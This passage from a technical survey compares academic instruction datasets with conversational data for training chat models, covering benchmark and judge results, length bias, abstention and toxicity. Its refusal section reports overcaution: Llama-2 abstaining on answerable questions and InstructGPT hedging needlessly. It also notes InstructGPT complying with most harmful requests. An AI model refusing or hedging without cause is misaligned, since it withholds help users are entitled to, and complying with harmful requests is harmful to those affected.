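Without ordinary text mixed in, preference training lowered the model's zero-shot SQuAD score by about 21 points. Adding the text recovered most of that loss, and labelers liked the responses about as much. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. Long Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value in tests on a smaller model, but this did not restore the scores.

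Some of the decline in benchmark scores came before preference training. On zero-shot DROP, the supervised model had already lost almost 12 points, and InstructGPT ended up at about the same level.

Some of the loss may also come from wordier answers, which F1 penalizes. As with the dialogue-trained version of OPT-IML, worked examples closed much of the gap. InstructGPT was 12 points behind GPT-3 on zero-shot DROP but only 2 points behind with examples, and on SQuAD the examples removed the difference. But preference training without the ordinary text still lowered the few-shot SQuAD score by 18 points, and we can't tell from the scores alone how many of those answers were wrong and how many were just wordy.

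Askell and colleagues, who also used the term, had found a way to get some of the same behaviour with fewer resources. They put 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. With this prompt, which left the models' weights unchanged, small models generally did worse on language and programming tests, while large ones did about as well as before. A large model can therefore be made to act helpfully without becoming less capable, at least by prompting.

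### Requests in later conversations

The requests in OpenAI's use-case table came from an unusual group of people. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. They were also using an early model, and people tend to stop making requests that a model can't handle. Later studies cover many more users, but none has a neutral sample.

In *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023), Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, a separate team from the University of Illinois and Microsoft, compared 94,145 samples of ShareGPT conversations with 2,911 English text datasets from the sharing site Hugging Face. GPT-4 named the task in each conversation sample. Three graduate students checked 100 of its answers and found none completely wrong.

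Question answering and text classification made up more than two-thirds of the datasets. In ShareGPT, almost every request was for free-form text or output in a form the user specified. Writing help accounted for about 21% of requests and programming help for about 20%. Siru Ouyang and colleagues identified six kinds of request that they consider overlooked in earlier research.

| Request | Share of ShareGPT | An example from the paper |
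|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | How Robert Frost uses metaphor in a poem |
| Evaluation | 4% | Scoring a résumé against a set of rules |
| Discussion | 3.8% | Whether to support local or overseas charities |
| Advice | 3% | Whether to worry about a father's insults and threats |
| Planning | 2.7% | An electric-car trip to Nice with limited daily driving |
| Design | 2.5% | Logo ideas for a start-up |

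Together these make up about 23% of the requests. Some have academic counterparts, but those are usually much narrower. Researchers often treated analysis as classification, for instance by having a system assign a passage from a financial report to one of 25 types of risk, whereas the person asking about Frost's poem wants a written analysis.

The headline contrast is somewhat overstated. "Question answering" is a kind of task, whereas "free-form text" describes the output, and a request can easily be both, as when the person asks about charities. The comparison also counts datasets without weighting them by their share of any training mixture, and the conversations come from people who chose to publish them. The study is better evidence about the form of the answers people needed than about how rarely they asked questions.

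People often ask assistants questions. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations on consumer accounts. About 49% of messages were "asking", 40% were "doing", such as requests to draft text or write a program, and 11% were "expressing", such as personal reflection and play. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for three-quarters of conversations.

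On these figures, practice at answering questions looks more relevant than it does in InstructGPT's use-case table, where the two question-answering categories add up to only 15%. The studies can't show a trend, because their categories and users differ. "Asking" is also much broader than question answering in a benchmark. OpenAI interprets it as a sign that people value ChatGPT as an adviser, and advice often depends on circumstances that no benchmark passage contains.

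OpenAI's more recent *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to produce something or complete a task at work as outside it. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking remain the leading uses. Multimedia, which the text-only collections didn't cover, has grown to 7.8% of messages. The data leave out business accounts and OpenAI's programming product Codex, so they probably understate technical and business use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes.

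None of these categories shows what people do with a response once they have it. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, using 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website in April and May 2026. Most users began with loosely specified requests. On a scale from 1 (a vague goal) to 5 (very precise language), the average was 2.74 and the most common score was 2.

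Users most often adapted Claude's output substantially, and they used it unchanged in only 13% to 21% of conversations, depending on the stakes. About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and in 79% of those the user actively tried to fix the problem.

A benchmark record has a fixed task and usually ends with the first answer, so it gives a model little practice at any of this. The details of the Claude study deserve some caution because a language model did the classifying, using instructions the researchers had refined on only ten conversations per measure. The users were also talking to a 2026 model. People may have given the assistants of 2022 simpler jobs and expected less back-and-forth because those assistants couldn't manage more.

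## Ablations of instruction mixtures in open chat models

OpenAI compared academic tasks with user requests on a base model that outsiders couldn't retrain. By 2023, open base models such as Meta's LLaMA were good enough to turn into chat models. Researchers could train copies of the same model on academic tasks, on conversations or on both, and measure the difference.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

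Yizhong Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind for the Tülu project. They trained twelve copies of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, each on a different dataset in the same chat format. They then tested the copies on standard benchmarks and on AlpacaEval's 805 open-ended instructions, using GPT-4 to judge the responses against those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Source of the answers | Average training answer (tokens) | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
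|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | Academic datasets | 31.2 | 50.6 | 3.2% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Academic datasets | 38.7 | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 | 30.4 | 5.0% |
| CoT | Academic datasets, with reasoning | 53.2 | 44.2 | 6.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 23.6 | 46.4 | 8.4% |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 45.6 | 13.7% |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 67.8 | 42.5 | 15.8% |
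| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 64.6 | 45.0 | 21.9% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 52.8 | 43.7 | 21.9% |
| Open Assistant | People | 212.5 | 43.3 | 58.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 46.9 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | Various chat models | 357.8 | 49.3 | 70.5% |

Training on Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score but the lowest win rate, and the three academic datasets produced three of the four lowest win rates. Increasing the base model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters barely changed the Flan V2 model's win rate, which was 3.1% at the smaller size, but raised the ShareGPT model's from 62.4% to 70.5%.

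Flan V2's lead on MMLU was small, however. LLaMA 13B scored 42.3 before instruction tuning, and training on ShareGPT, which contains no academic collections, produced most of the same gain. The academic data had a clearer advantage on TyDiQA, a reading test in eleven languages, where Super-NaturalInstructions scored 50.2, Flan V2 47.2 and ShareGPT 30.5. But TyDiQA uses F1, which penalizes extra words, so some of ShareGPT's deficit probably comes from wordy answers.

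Training on CoT, which contains written-out reasoning, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.5 to 40.0, the best result of the twelve. The same model won only 6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, so learning to show its working didn't make it much better at open-ended requests.

Training on short answers could also damage skills that involve more writing. On BIG-Bench Hard, the 7B model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 37.4 when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, but 3.3 when they also included step-by-step reasoning. Its base model scored about 33 either way. The 13B version scored only 9.4 and 4.5 in the same two settings, so a habit of answering briefly may not be the only cause of the low scores.

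### Separating answer length from other causes

Win rates mostly rise with the length of the training answers (the rank correlation in the table is about 0.8). But the academic datasets also differ from the others in their tasks and in who wrote the answers, and a few comparisons help to separate these causes.

Researchers generated two non-academic datasets, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, with OpenAI models. The answers in both are even shorter than Flan V2's. Models trained on them won only 5.0% and 8.4% of comparisons, so non-academic datasets can also do very badly on this test.

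Self-Instruct is a weak example because its answers came from a GPT-3 base model, and training on it also lowered most benchmark scores. Unnatural Instructions is a better example because it raised the MMLU score by 4 points. The model trained on it still won more than twice as often as the Flan V2 model, even though its training answers were the shortest of all, which suggests that answer length wasn't Flan V2's only problem.

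Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca come closest to a controlled experiment, because they were trained on the same 52,002 prompts. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's increased the average length from 64.6 to 161.8 tokens and almost tripled the model's win rate, from 21.9% to 63.1%.

The two sets of answers differed in more than length. GPT-4 writes better than text-davinci-003, and it was also the judge, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The models were compared against text-davinci-003, which also wrote Alpaca's training answers, so a model that imitated those answers perfectly could expect to win only about half of its comparisons.

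The answers in Baize and CoT are nearly the same length (52.8 and 53.2 tokens) but very different in content. Baize consists of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself. The model trained on Baize won 21.9% of its comparisons, while the model trained on CoT won 6.0%. The kind of request and the manner of the answer must explain the gap, or possibly the number of examples, since Baize had about twice as many.

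Dolly is another exception that answer length alone does not explain. Its answers are longer than Alpaca's, yet the model trained on it won less often, at 13.7%. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly from scratch, but many of its requests resemble benchmark tasks. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) lists its categories, which include classification, information extraction, summarization and closed-book question answering. Dolly is also the smallest of the twelve datasets, with about 15,000 examples, though other experiments have produced good chat models from far fewer.

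Longer training answers probably raise win rates, but length is not the only factor. Academic data is at a disadvantage on a test like AlpacaEval because its answers are short and its tasks are unlike the test's requests.

### Academic tasks mixed with conversations

Developers of chat models rarely relied on academic tasks alone, so the effect of these tasks within a mixture matters more. Academic tasks make up 80% of the examples in Tülu's "human" mixture, and the rest come from Dolly and Open Assistant, yet the 13B model trained on this mixture won 35.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

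If each dataset influenced the win rate in proportion to its number of examples, the rate would be only about 13%. The conversations had much more influence than their share of the examples would suggest, perhaps because they and Dolly supply most of the answer tokens. The result also fits the evidence that a model can learn one style for benchmark questions and another for everything else.

The human mixture did worse on AlpacaEval than Open Assistant alone, which had a win rate of 58.1%, but it scored higher on MMLU (50.2 against 43.3) and GSM8K (38.5 against 15.0). Similarly, the full Tülu mixture had a lower win rate than ShareGPT alone (56.5% against 70.5%) but did better on GSM8K and TyDiQA.

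These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the academic tasks because each mixture adds several datasets at once. Yizhong Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the full mixture without Flan V2, which would have been the most direct test.

#### Adding P3 to Alpaca and Code-Alpaca

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), a separate team, ran a cleaner experiment in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They took 20,000 examples each from P3, Alpaca and Code-Alpaca, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models on every combination of the three sets. Counting the model without fine-tuning, this gave eight versions at each of two sizes.

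The researchers measured benchmark performance as an average over six tests, including MMLU. To measure chat performance, they had GPT-4 rate each model's responses to 1,180 requests on eight skills, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The untrained models have no chat score because they couldn't follow the instructions.

| Training data | Benchmarks, 7B | Chat skills, 7B | Benchmarks, 13B | Chat skills, 13B |
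|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | – | 58.8 | – |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | 56.2 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca and Code-Alpaca | 56.1 | 61.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Code-Alpaca and P3 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 61.9 | 58.2 |
| All three | 57.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 61.4 |

Adding P3 lowered the chat score in all six comparisons, by between 1.6 and 4.2 points. The researchers trained each version only once, so any one difference could be partly chance, but all six would be unlikely to go the same way by chance. They added P3 without removing any other data, so the model trained on Alpaca and P3 had the same 20,000 Alpaca examples as the model trained on Alpaca alone.

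The P3-only models scored about 15 points below the Alpaca models. Adding Alpaca to P3 closed more than 80% of that gap at both model sizes. Most of the gap therefore came from what P3 lacked, and a much smaller part came from P3 harming models that also had other data to learn from.

P3 also brought modest benefits, raising the benchmark average by 3.6 points over the base 7B model and 2.3 points over the base 13B model. Adding it to Alpaca lowered chat scores by 2 or 3 points but didn't change the benchmark average at either size, because Alpaca had already produced much of the same gain.

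The ratings for individual skills give some idea of what the P3-only model did wrong. These are the ratings for six of the eight skills at the 7B size.

| Skill | Alpaca | P3 | Alpaca and P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.4 |
| Factuality | 55.4 | 40.0 | 51.4 |
| Completeness | 48.0 | 29.0 | 45.0 |
| Insightfulness | 50.4 | 30.4 | 46.0 |
| Readability | 88.0 | 64.4 | 84.2 |
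| Conciseness | 81.6 | 68.6 | 80.8 |

P3 barely affected logical correctness but lowered completeness by 19 points, as one would expect from a model that gives the right answer and stops. If someone asks how to prepare for a job interview, for example, the answer "practise" is correct but leaves out nearly everything they need.

The low score for conciseness is more surprising, since P3's targets are mostly short. GPT-4 may have given poor answers low marks on every skill, including conciseness. Or the model's answers may not always have been short, for example because it sometimes repeated itself. Renxi Wang and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

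Training on P3 also hurt programming performance. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the 13B model solved 15.4% of problems at the first attempt before instruction tuning and 0.3% after training on P3 alone. Adding Code-Alpaca to P3 raised this to 18.2%. The right additional data could also make up for most of the harm P3 did to chat performance.

The researchers also varied the ratio of specialized data to Alpaca for the 7B model. Benchmark and programming scores peaked at 1.5 P3 examples and 1.5 Code-Alpaca examples per Alpaca example. They did not measure chat performance at these ratios, so the experiment doesn't show how much P3 a mixture can contain before the model's chat answers get noticeably worse.

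#### Small amounts of each

Academic-style data doesn't always make chat worse. Jha and colleagues trained MPT, a family of open base models, on three datasets. LIMA contains 1,000 carefully selected requests with long answers. The other two, Instruct-v1 and Instruct-v3, are larger and only partly academic. Instruct-v1 combines Dolly with conversations collected by Anthropic, and Instruct-v3 adds reading comprehension, mathematics and database queries to a subset of Instruct-v1.

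The models trained on the Instruct sets did better on 34 benchmarks, but GPT-4 chose the LIMA models' answers more often. At 30 billion parameters, it chose LIMA over the full Instruct-v3 in 60.7% of comparisons. It still favored LIMA when the test requests came from Instruct-v3, so LIMA's advantage on its own kind of request doesn't fully explain the result.

The amount of data mattered less than what was in it. Training on 1,000 random examples from Instruct-v3 gave about the same benchmark performance as training on all 56,200. A 30B model trained on these 1,000 examples plus LIMA almost matched one trained on the full Instruct-v3 on benchmarks. GPT-4 preferred the combined-data model to the LIMA-only model in 46.7% of comparisons, close enough to half that the difference could easily be chance.

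GPT-4 preferred the 7B model trained on LIMA and 5,000 Instruct-v1 examples to the one trained on LIMA alone 65.1% of the time. But much of Instruct-v1 is conversation, so the 30B result is more relevant to academic tasks. It suggests that adding a small amount of benchmark-style data, roughly equal to the amount of chat data, can improve benchmark scores with little loss in chat quality. LIMA also contains some examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, selected for quality.

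#### Conversations after academic tasks

Developers can also train a model on academic tasks first and general requests afterwards. Flan-Alpaca appears to be Flan-T5 trained further on Alpaca, although Chia, Hong and colleagues (2024) list its base model only as T5 in *INSTRUCTEVAL*. They compared the 11-billion-parameter versions of Flan-T5 and Flan-Alpaca on five problem-solving benchmarks and 200 writing requests, such as a memo to a team or a poem about nature. ChatGPT rated the writing from 1 to 5.

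| Model | Problem solving | Relevance of writing | Coherence of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 50.8 | 2.58 | 3.15 |
| Flan-Alpaca | 45.3 | 3.51 | 3.46 |

Flan-Alpaca's writing was much more relevant to the request than Flan-T5's and somewhat more coherent. Most of its loss in problem solving came from BIG-Bench Hard, where it scored 23.3 against Flan-T5's 43.9. If Flan-Alpaca did start from Flan-T5, academic training didn't prevent it from later learning to write useful answers, though it lost some of its earlier gains during the later training.

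Flan-T5 was better at choosing helpful responses than at writing them. In a test based on Askell and colleagues' definition of an assistant, the model had to select the most suitable response to a conversation. Flan-T5 did so for 75.3% of the helpfulness items, compared with 54.8% for the original T5 and 81.4% for Flan-Alpaca. The test had only 59 such items, and its format resembles the multiple-choice tasks in FLAN. Still, after academic training the model seems to have had some of the knowledge about helpfulness that an assistant needs, but not to have learned to use it in its own answers.

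This did not happen with every academic collection. Tk-Instruct, which learned from Super-NaturalInstructions, also scored 54.8% on helpfulness, no better than the base model.

### Length bias in model judges

Most of the chat results above rely on language models as judges, which is a serious weakness. If GPT-4 rates long answers higher just for their length, a model trained on short academic answers will lose even when people would be happy with its responses.

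Yizhong Wang and colleagues found that, across their 13B models, the average number of unique tokens in a model's responses had a correlation of 0.96 with its win rate. They also built a dummy judge that always chose the response with more unique tokens. Its win rates were generally too high, but a linear fit to them accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates (R² = 0.91).

Better answers to open-ended requests are often longer and use more varied words, because a travel plan or a comparison of two jobs needs some detail, so even a correlation this strong doesn't prove that GPT-4 was counting tokens. Yizhong Wang and colleagues doubt that it was merely counting, but they conclude that its preferences can hide differences in what models can do.

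"How Far Can Camels Go?" reports human ratings of responses to 332 instructions. Eighteen researchers and students marked a response as acceptable if it answered the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself, and then chose the more helpful of two responses. They generally preferred the full 65B Tülu model to the human-mixture model of the same size, so adding conversations and answers from OpenAI's models made the responses better in people's judgment.

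But the raters and GPT-4 ranked the 7B Tülu model and the 65B human-mixture model differently. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, the 7B model won 48.6% of its comparisons and the 65B model won 43.4%, while the human raters accepted the 65B model's responses more often. Since the human mixture consists mostly of academic examples, GPT-4 may have undervalued correct but plain answers. The raters did not judge a model trained only on academic tasks, so Flan V2's 3.2% win rate reflects only GPT-4's judgments.

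One remedy is AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as its opponent's. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between this win rate and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers.

The same study tested models at different strengths of instruction tuning, from the base model to the fully tuned version. The best score on benchmark tasks with worked examples always came from a model with less than full tuning. The fully tuned model usually had the highest length-controlled win rate, and in the few cases where a partly tuned model beat it, the margin was small. So even after correcting for length, the tuning strength that gives the best chat quality can differ from the one that gives the best benchmark scores. The study didn't vary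 the share of academic data, so its results don't show how Flan V2 would do with the same correction.

The best evidence that the academic models' weakness is real is OpenAI's earlier comparison, which used human judges. The FLAN model clearly lost there too, but it won about 30% of comparisons rather than 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the opponents and requests were different. GPT-4's preference for long, varied answers probably accounts for some of the measured gap but not all of it.

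### FLAN on newer base models

In 2023, the case for academic data was that it improved benchmark scores. Results with later base models are less favourable. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they trained each base model on 1,000 examples from one of ten datasets.

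Three of these datasets were the knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension parts of FLAN. FLAN lowered most scores across 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and chat. The exception was Natural Questions, which was in the knowledge part of the training data. Alpaca and UltraChat, a set of ChatGPT-generated conversations, generally improved scores.

Differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict Tülu's, in which Flan V2 raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score by more than 8 points. Harada and colleagues used only 1,000 examples from a few datasets, whereas the Tülu team used 100,000 from a much wider selection. Harada's team also used FLAN templates without lists of permitted answers. Many of their base models were newer and stronger, so they may have had less to learn from academic tasks.

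#### Perplexity and length

Harada and colleagues also looked for properties of a dataset that predict how much it helps. The best predictor was perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the base model finds the text. For N tokens it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the base model gives to each token. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger improvements. Perplexity was a better predictor than length or similarity in meaning between the training data and the test.

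A short answer can have high perplexity just because it ends early. In the earlier example, a base model gave "gravity" a probability of 0.6 and the end of the answer a probability of 0.1, for a perplexity of about 4.1. If the ending had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be only 1.8. In an answer of 300 tokens, one unlikely ending would hardly change the perplexity. This might partly explain why FLAN did badly, though Harada and colleagues did not test it.

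The study reports only a modest link between a dataset's average length and its benefits, but the lengths appear to include the prompts. FLAN's reading comprehension examples average 262 words, which must be mostly passages, since the answers are short. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether longer answers help.

The response-ratio experiments by Necula and colleagues did separate answers from prompts. But they compare parts of FLAN with one another, so they don't show whether a chat mixture is better with or without FLAN.

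#### Automatic changes to the mixture

Recent work has also moved towards adjusting mixtures automatically. *DYNAMIXSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the shares of datasets in two later Tülu mixtures during training. Every 50 steps, the method tries a small update on a batch from each dataset and measures how much the loss falls. Datasets with larger falls get a larger share, but the method keeps the shares fairly close to their original proportions.

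With Llama 3.1 8B and the second Tülu mixture, which still includes FLAN, this raised the average over ten benchmarks from 50.0 to 52.6. Giving every dataset an equal share lowered the average to 46.7.

In a preliminary experiment that complicates the finding about perplexity, the same team divided the second Tülu mixture into three parts according to how well another language model predicted the text, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The most predictable part was best for programming and mathematics, with an average of 22.3 against 20.0 for the least predictable. For knowledge and reasoning the order was reversed, with 28.5 for the most predictable part and 29.6 for the least. These differences are small, but they suggest that the value of less predictable data depends on the skill a developer wants.

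Shin and colleagues deliberately optimized the whole mixture and did not analyse individual datasets, so their results don't show how much FLAN contributed. None of their ten benchmarks compares open-ended answers. The closest is IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions that a program can verify, and its score rose from 42.3 to 45.9. A method like this could change FLAN's share of the mixture without showing whether the model had become more pleasant or more useful to talk to.

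## Refusal and abstention: what the benchmarks taught and left out

A helpful assistant sometimes declines to answer, either because answering could cause harm (refusal) or because it doesn't know the answer (abstention). It should refuse to help someone track a former partner's phone, and it should abstain when asked for a stranger's birthday that it doesn't know. The assistant might say "I can't help with that" in both cases, but refusal requires a judgment about what could happen if it complied, while abstention requires a judgment about what it knows or can work out.

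The academic collections included data related to both, mostly in the form of labels.

### Unanswerable questions

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a program could do well by always copying the most likely phrase. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 to prevent this. Crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 extra questions that look answerable from the paragraph but aren't. QuAC, a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia articles, also has a label for questions the text doesn't answer.

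FLAN includes both datasets. Its SQuAD 2.0 templates have an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage doesn't contain the answer, and that word is the target for the unanswerable questions SQuAD 2.0 added.

The label "unanswerable" describes the passage, so if a paragraph about a battle leaves out the date, the label is correct even for a model that has learned the date elsewhere. This trains the model to compare a question with a text, but not to judge its own knowledge. In closed-book datasets, where that judgment would be useful, the target is always an answer, whether or not the model has learned the fact.

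In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models trained on academic collections. They gave each model questions paired with passages, and in two of the three datasets about half or more of the questions were unanswerable. One prompt only asked for an answer, while the other added a hint about what to do if the question couldn't be answered.

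The F1 scores below measure how well the model picked out the unanswerable questions, not word overlap. Any attempt at an answer counts as treating the question as answerable.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | With hint | Natural Questions | With hint | MuSiQue | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 37.3 | 91.5 | 5.7 | 85.6 | 8.2 | 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 46.3 | 92.3 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 6.8 | 67.3 |
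| OPT-IML (30B) | 43.9 | 85.4 | 21.8 | 85.3 | 17.1 | 54.1 |

If nearly all of Flan-T5's abstentions were right, a score of 37.3 means that it identified about 23% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions without the hint. On Natural Questions it identified about 3%. The hint made a very large difference, but it also lowered exact match on the answerable questions modestly, by about 7% on average.

The models' internal activations also seemed to indicate that a question had no answer, even when the models made one up. Slobodkin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the activations for 800 questions, and it could separate answerable from unanswerable questions fairly easily. A classifier trained on one dataset also worked on the others.

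These models could often recognize an unanswerable question, but mostly didn't act on it unless the prompt mentioned the possibility. FLAN's templates also mention it, which may be part of the reason. A model trained on them could learn that "unanswerable" is an acceptable reply when the instruction offers it, without learning what to do when the instruction doesn't. This is an inference, since the experiment included no version of the models trained without SQuAD 2.0.

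#### Irrelevant passages

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* reports a test closer to how a search assistant works. Each model received a question and a loosely related but useless passage from below the thousandth search result. In early trials, Flan-T5 and Alpaca never declined to answer.

The researchers then told the models to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. They used the same instruction with the correct passage to see whether it made the models too cautious. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model abstained.

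| Model | Natural Questions, irrelevant passage | Natural Questions, correct passage | HotpotQA, irrelevant | HotpotQA, correct | TopiOCQA, irrelevant | TopiOCQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92.0 | 24.8 | 77.1 | 1.6 | 40.8 | 7.7 |
| Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4 | 47.4 | 98.2 | 25.5 | 88.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama-2 | 97.8 | 57.8 | 97.7 | 61.5 | 79.1 | 52.4 |

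Flan-T5 did surprisingly well on the first two datasets. It abstained slightly less often than GPT-3.5 when the passage was useless, but far less often when the passage was good. Llama-2 declined to answer more than half of the questions even when it had been given the answer. For someone searching a company's documents, Flan-T5 might well have been more useful than Llama-2.

But Natural Questions and HotpotQA were both in Flan-T5's training data. On TopiOCQA, a conversational dataset outside that data, it answered from an irrelevant passage about 59% of the time, so what it had learned about abstaining evidently didn't carry over well.

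Alpaca, which wasn't trained on the academic collections, almost never followed the instruction, so the tendency to answer regardless doesn't come only from academic data. The comparison suggests that training on unanswerable questions helped Flan-T5, though the two models also differ in size and base model.

### Toxicity as a label

The collections also have plenty of data about harmful language, almost all of it for classification. A typical task in Super-NaturalInstructions is to decide whether a comment from a website is toxic. The correct response to an abusive comment is a label such as "toxic", and a refusal would be wrong.

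Recognizing insults is a useful skill for a model, since a moderator with 10,000 comments to check needs one that will read the abusive ones. However, the classification tasks give the model no practice in deciding whether to write an insult. The request to classify is always legitimate, so the model has no reason to refuse.

A few tasks even train the model to write something objectionable. One task in Super-NaturalInstructions gives the model an incomplete sentence about a group of people and asks for a word that turns it into a stereotype, with that word as the target output. The task is based on StereoSet, a dataset with the sensible purpose of measuring bias, but training on the task teaches the model to comply with a request that many later assistants would refuse.

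### Forced choices

Lists of permitted answers usually don't include an option to abstain. In a sentiment dataset, even a lukewarm review has the target "positive" or "negative".

Suppose annotators label a certain kind of mixed review positive 60% of the time and negative 40% of the time. The training loss is lowest when the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.4, which leaves nothing for "it's hard to tell". If the software then prints only the most probable answer, the user sees "positive" and can't tell that it was a close call, even though the model's probabilities contain some information about its uncertainty.

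Rank classification is stricter still, since a model that would have preferred to abstain gets a prediction anyway.

FLAN's inference label "It's impossible to say" is a partial exception, but like "unanswerable" it is a claim about the text supplied.

Training on thousands of forced choices plausibly makes a model more likely to commit to an answer in conversation. I'm not aware of an ablation that tests this, and Alpaca's results give reason to doubt it, because Alpaca abstained just as rarely without that kind of training.

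### Toxicity and truthfulness by training dataset

Yizhong Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test in the Tülu comparison of training datasets. They measured toxicity with ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to elicit hateful text about 14 groups. They gave each model 500 prompts per group to complete and used a classifier to label each completion as toxic or not.

They also used TruthfulQA, which has 818 questions that invite common misconceptions. Classifiers judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Saying "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so the informativeness score gives a rough idea of how often a model abstained. The table shows results for the 13B models, in percent.

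| Training data | Toxic completions | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 30.8 | 95.1 | 26.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 77.3 | 27.8 | 96.8 | 25.1 |
| Flan V2 | 61.4 | 42.1 | 91.2 | 33.4 |
| CoT | 43.9 | 41.6 | 92.7 | 35.5 |
| Alpaca | 58.1 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 39.8 |
| Open Assistant | 5.2 | 57.2 | 91.3 | 48.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 1.2 | 69.0 | 87.5 | 56.7 |
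| ShareGPT | 2.5 | 68.5 | 91.2 | 60.0 |
| Human mixture | 76.9 | 33.3 | 98.4 | 32.1 |
| Full Tülu mixture | 0.1 | 47.0 | 94.6 | 41.6 |

Super-NaturalInstructions contains many toxicity detection tasks, yet training on it reduced toxic completions by only 5 points, and at 7B the change was negligible (85.4% to 85.3%). Learning to label toxic text evidently did little to stop the model from writing it. Flan V2 helped more, but unevenly. The 13B model trained on it wrote toxic completions for 33% of the prompts about Muslims and 89% of those about people with mental disabilities.

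Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same prompts, so the drop from 58.1% to 1.2% must come from the answers. GPT-4 had been through preference training, and a model trained to imitate its answers apparently picked up some of its restraint. Much of the caution in open chat models probably came from answers copied from commercial assistants.

The academic data sometimes outweighed the conversations. A model trained only on Open Assistant produced 5.2% toxic completions, but one trained on the human mixture, which includes Open Assistant, produced 76.9%. A model trained on the full mixture produced only 0.1%, even though about two-fifths of the mixture's examples were academic. It seems academic tasks could dilute a modest amount of restraint but didn't prevent a model from learning restraint from enough other data.

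Toxicity scores don't count refusals. A model can avoid a toxic completion by declining, changing the subject or writing something bland, and the classifier treats all three alike.

Training on Flan V2 raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA by 11 points, while training on ShareGPT raised it by 38. The models trained on academic data rarely abstained, although the test prompt included an example of how to do so. The ShareGPT model with 30 billion parameters was the most truthful of the Tülu team's models at 81.4%, but only 71.0% of its answers were informative, so some of its truthfulness came from noncommittal answers.

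### Where hedging and refusal came from

Hedging differs from refusal and abstention because the model does answer, but surrounds the answer with qualifications. Long Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged needlessly. When asked a simple question, it might say that there was no one answer and list several possibilities, even when one was fairly clearly right. They suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and the reward model had learned to favour hedging.

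Academic tasks, whose targets contain few caveats, are an unlikely source for this habit.

InstructGPT still carried out most harmful requests, which Long Ouyang and colleagues describe as perhaps its greatest limitation. Labelers who ranked outputs for training were supposed to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness, so the data gave the model limited training in refusing.

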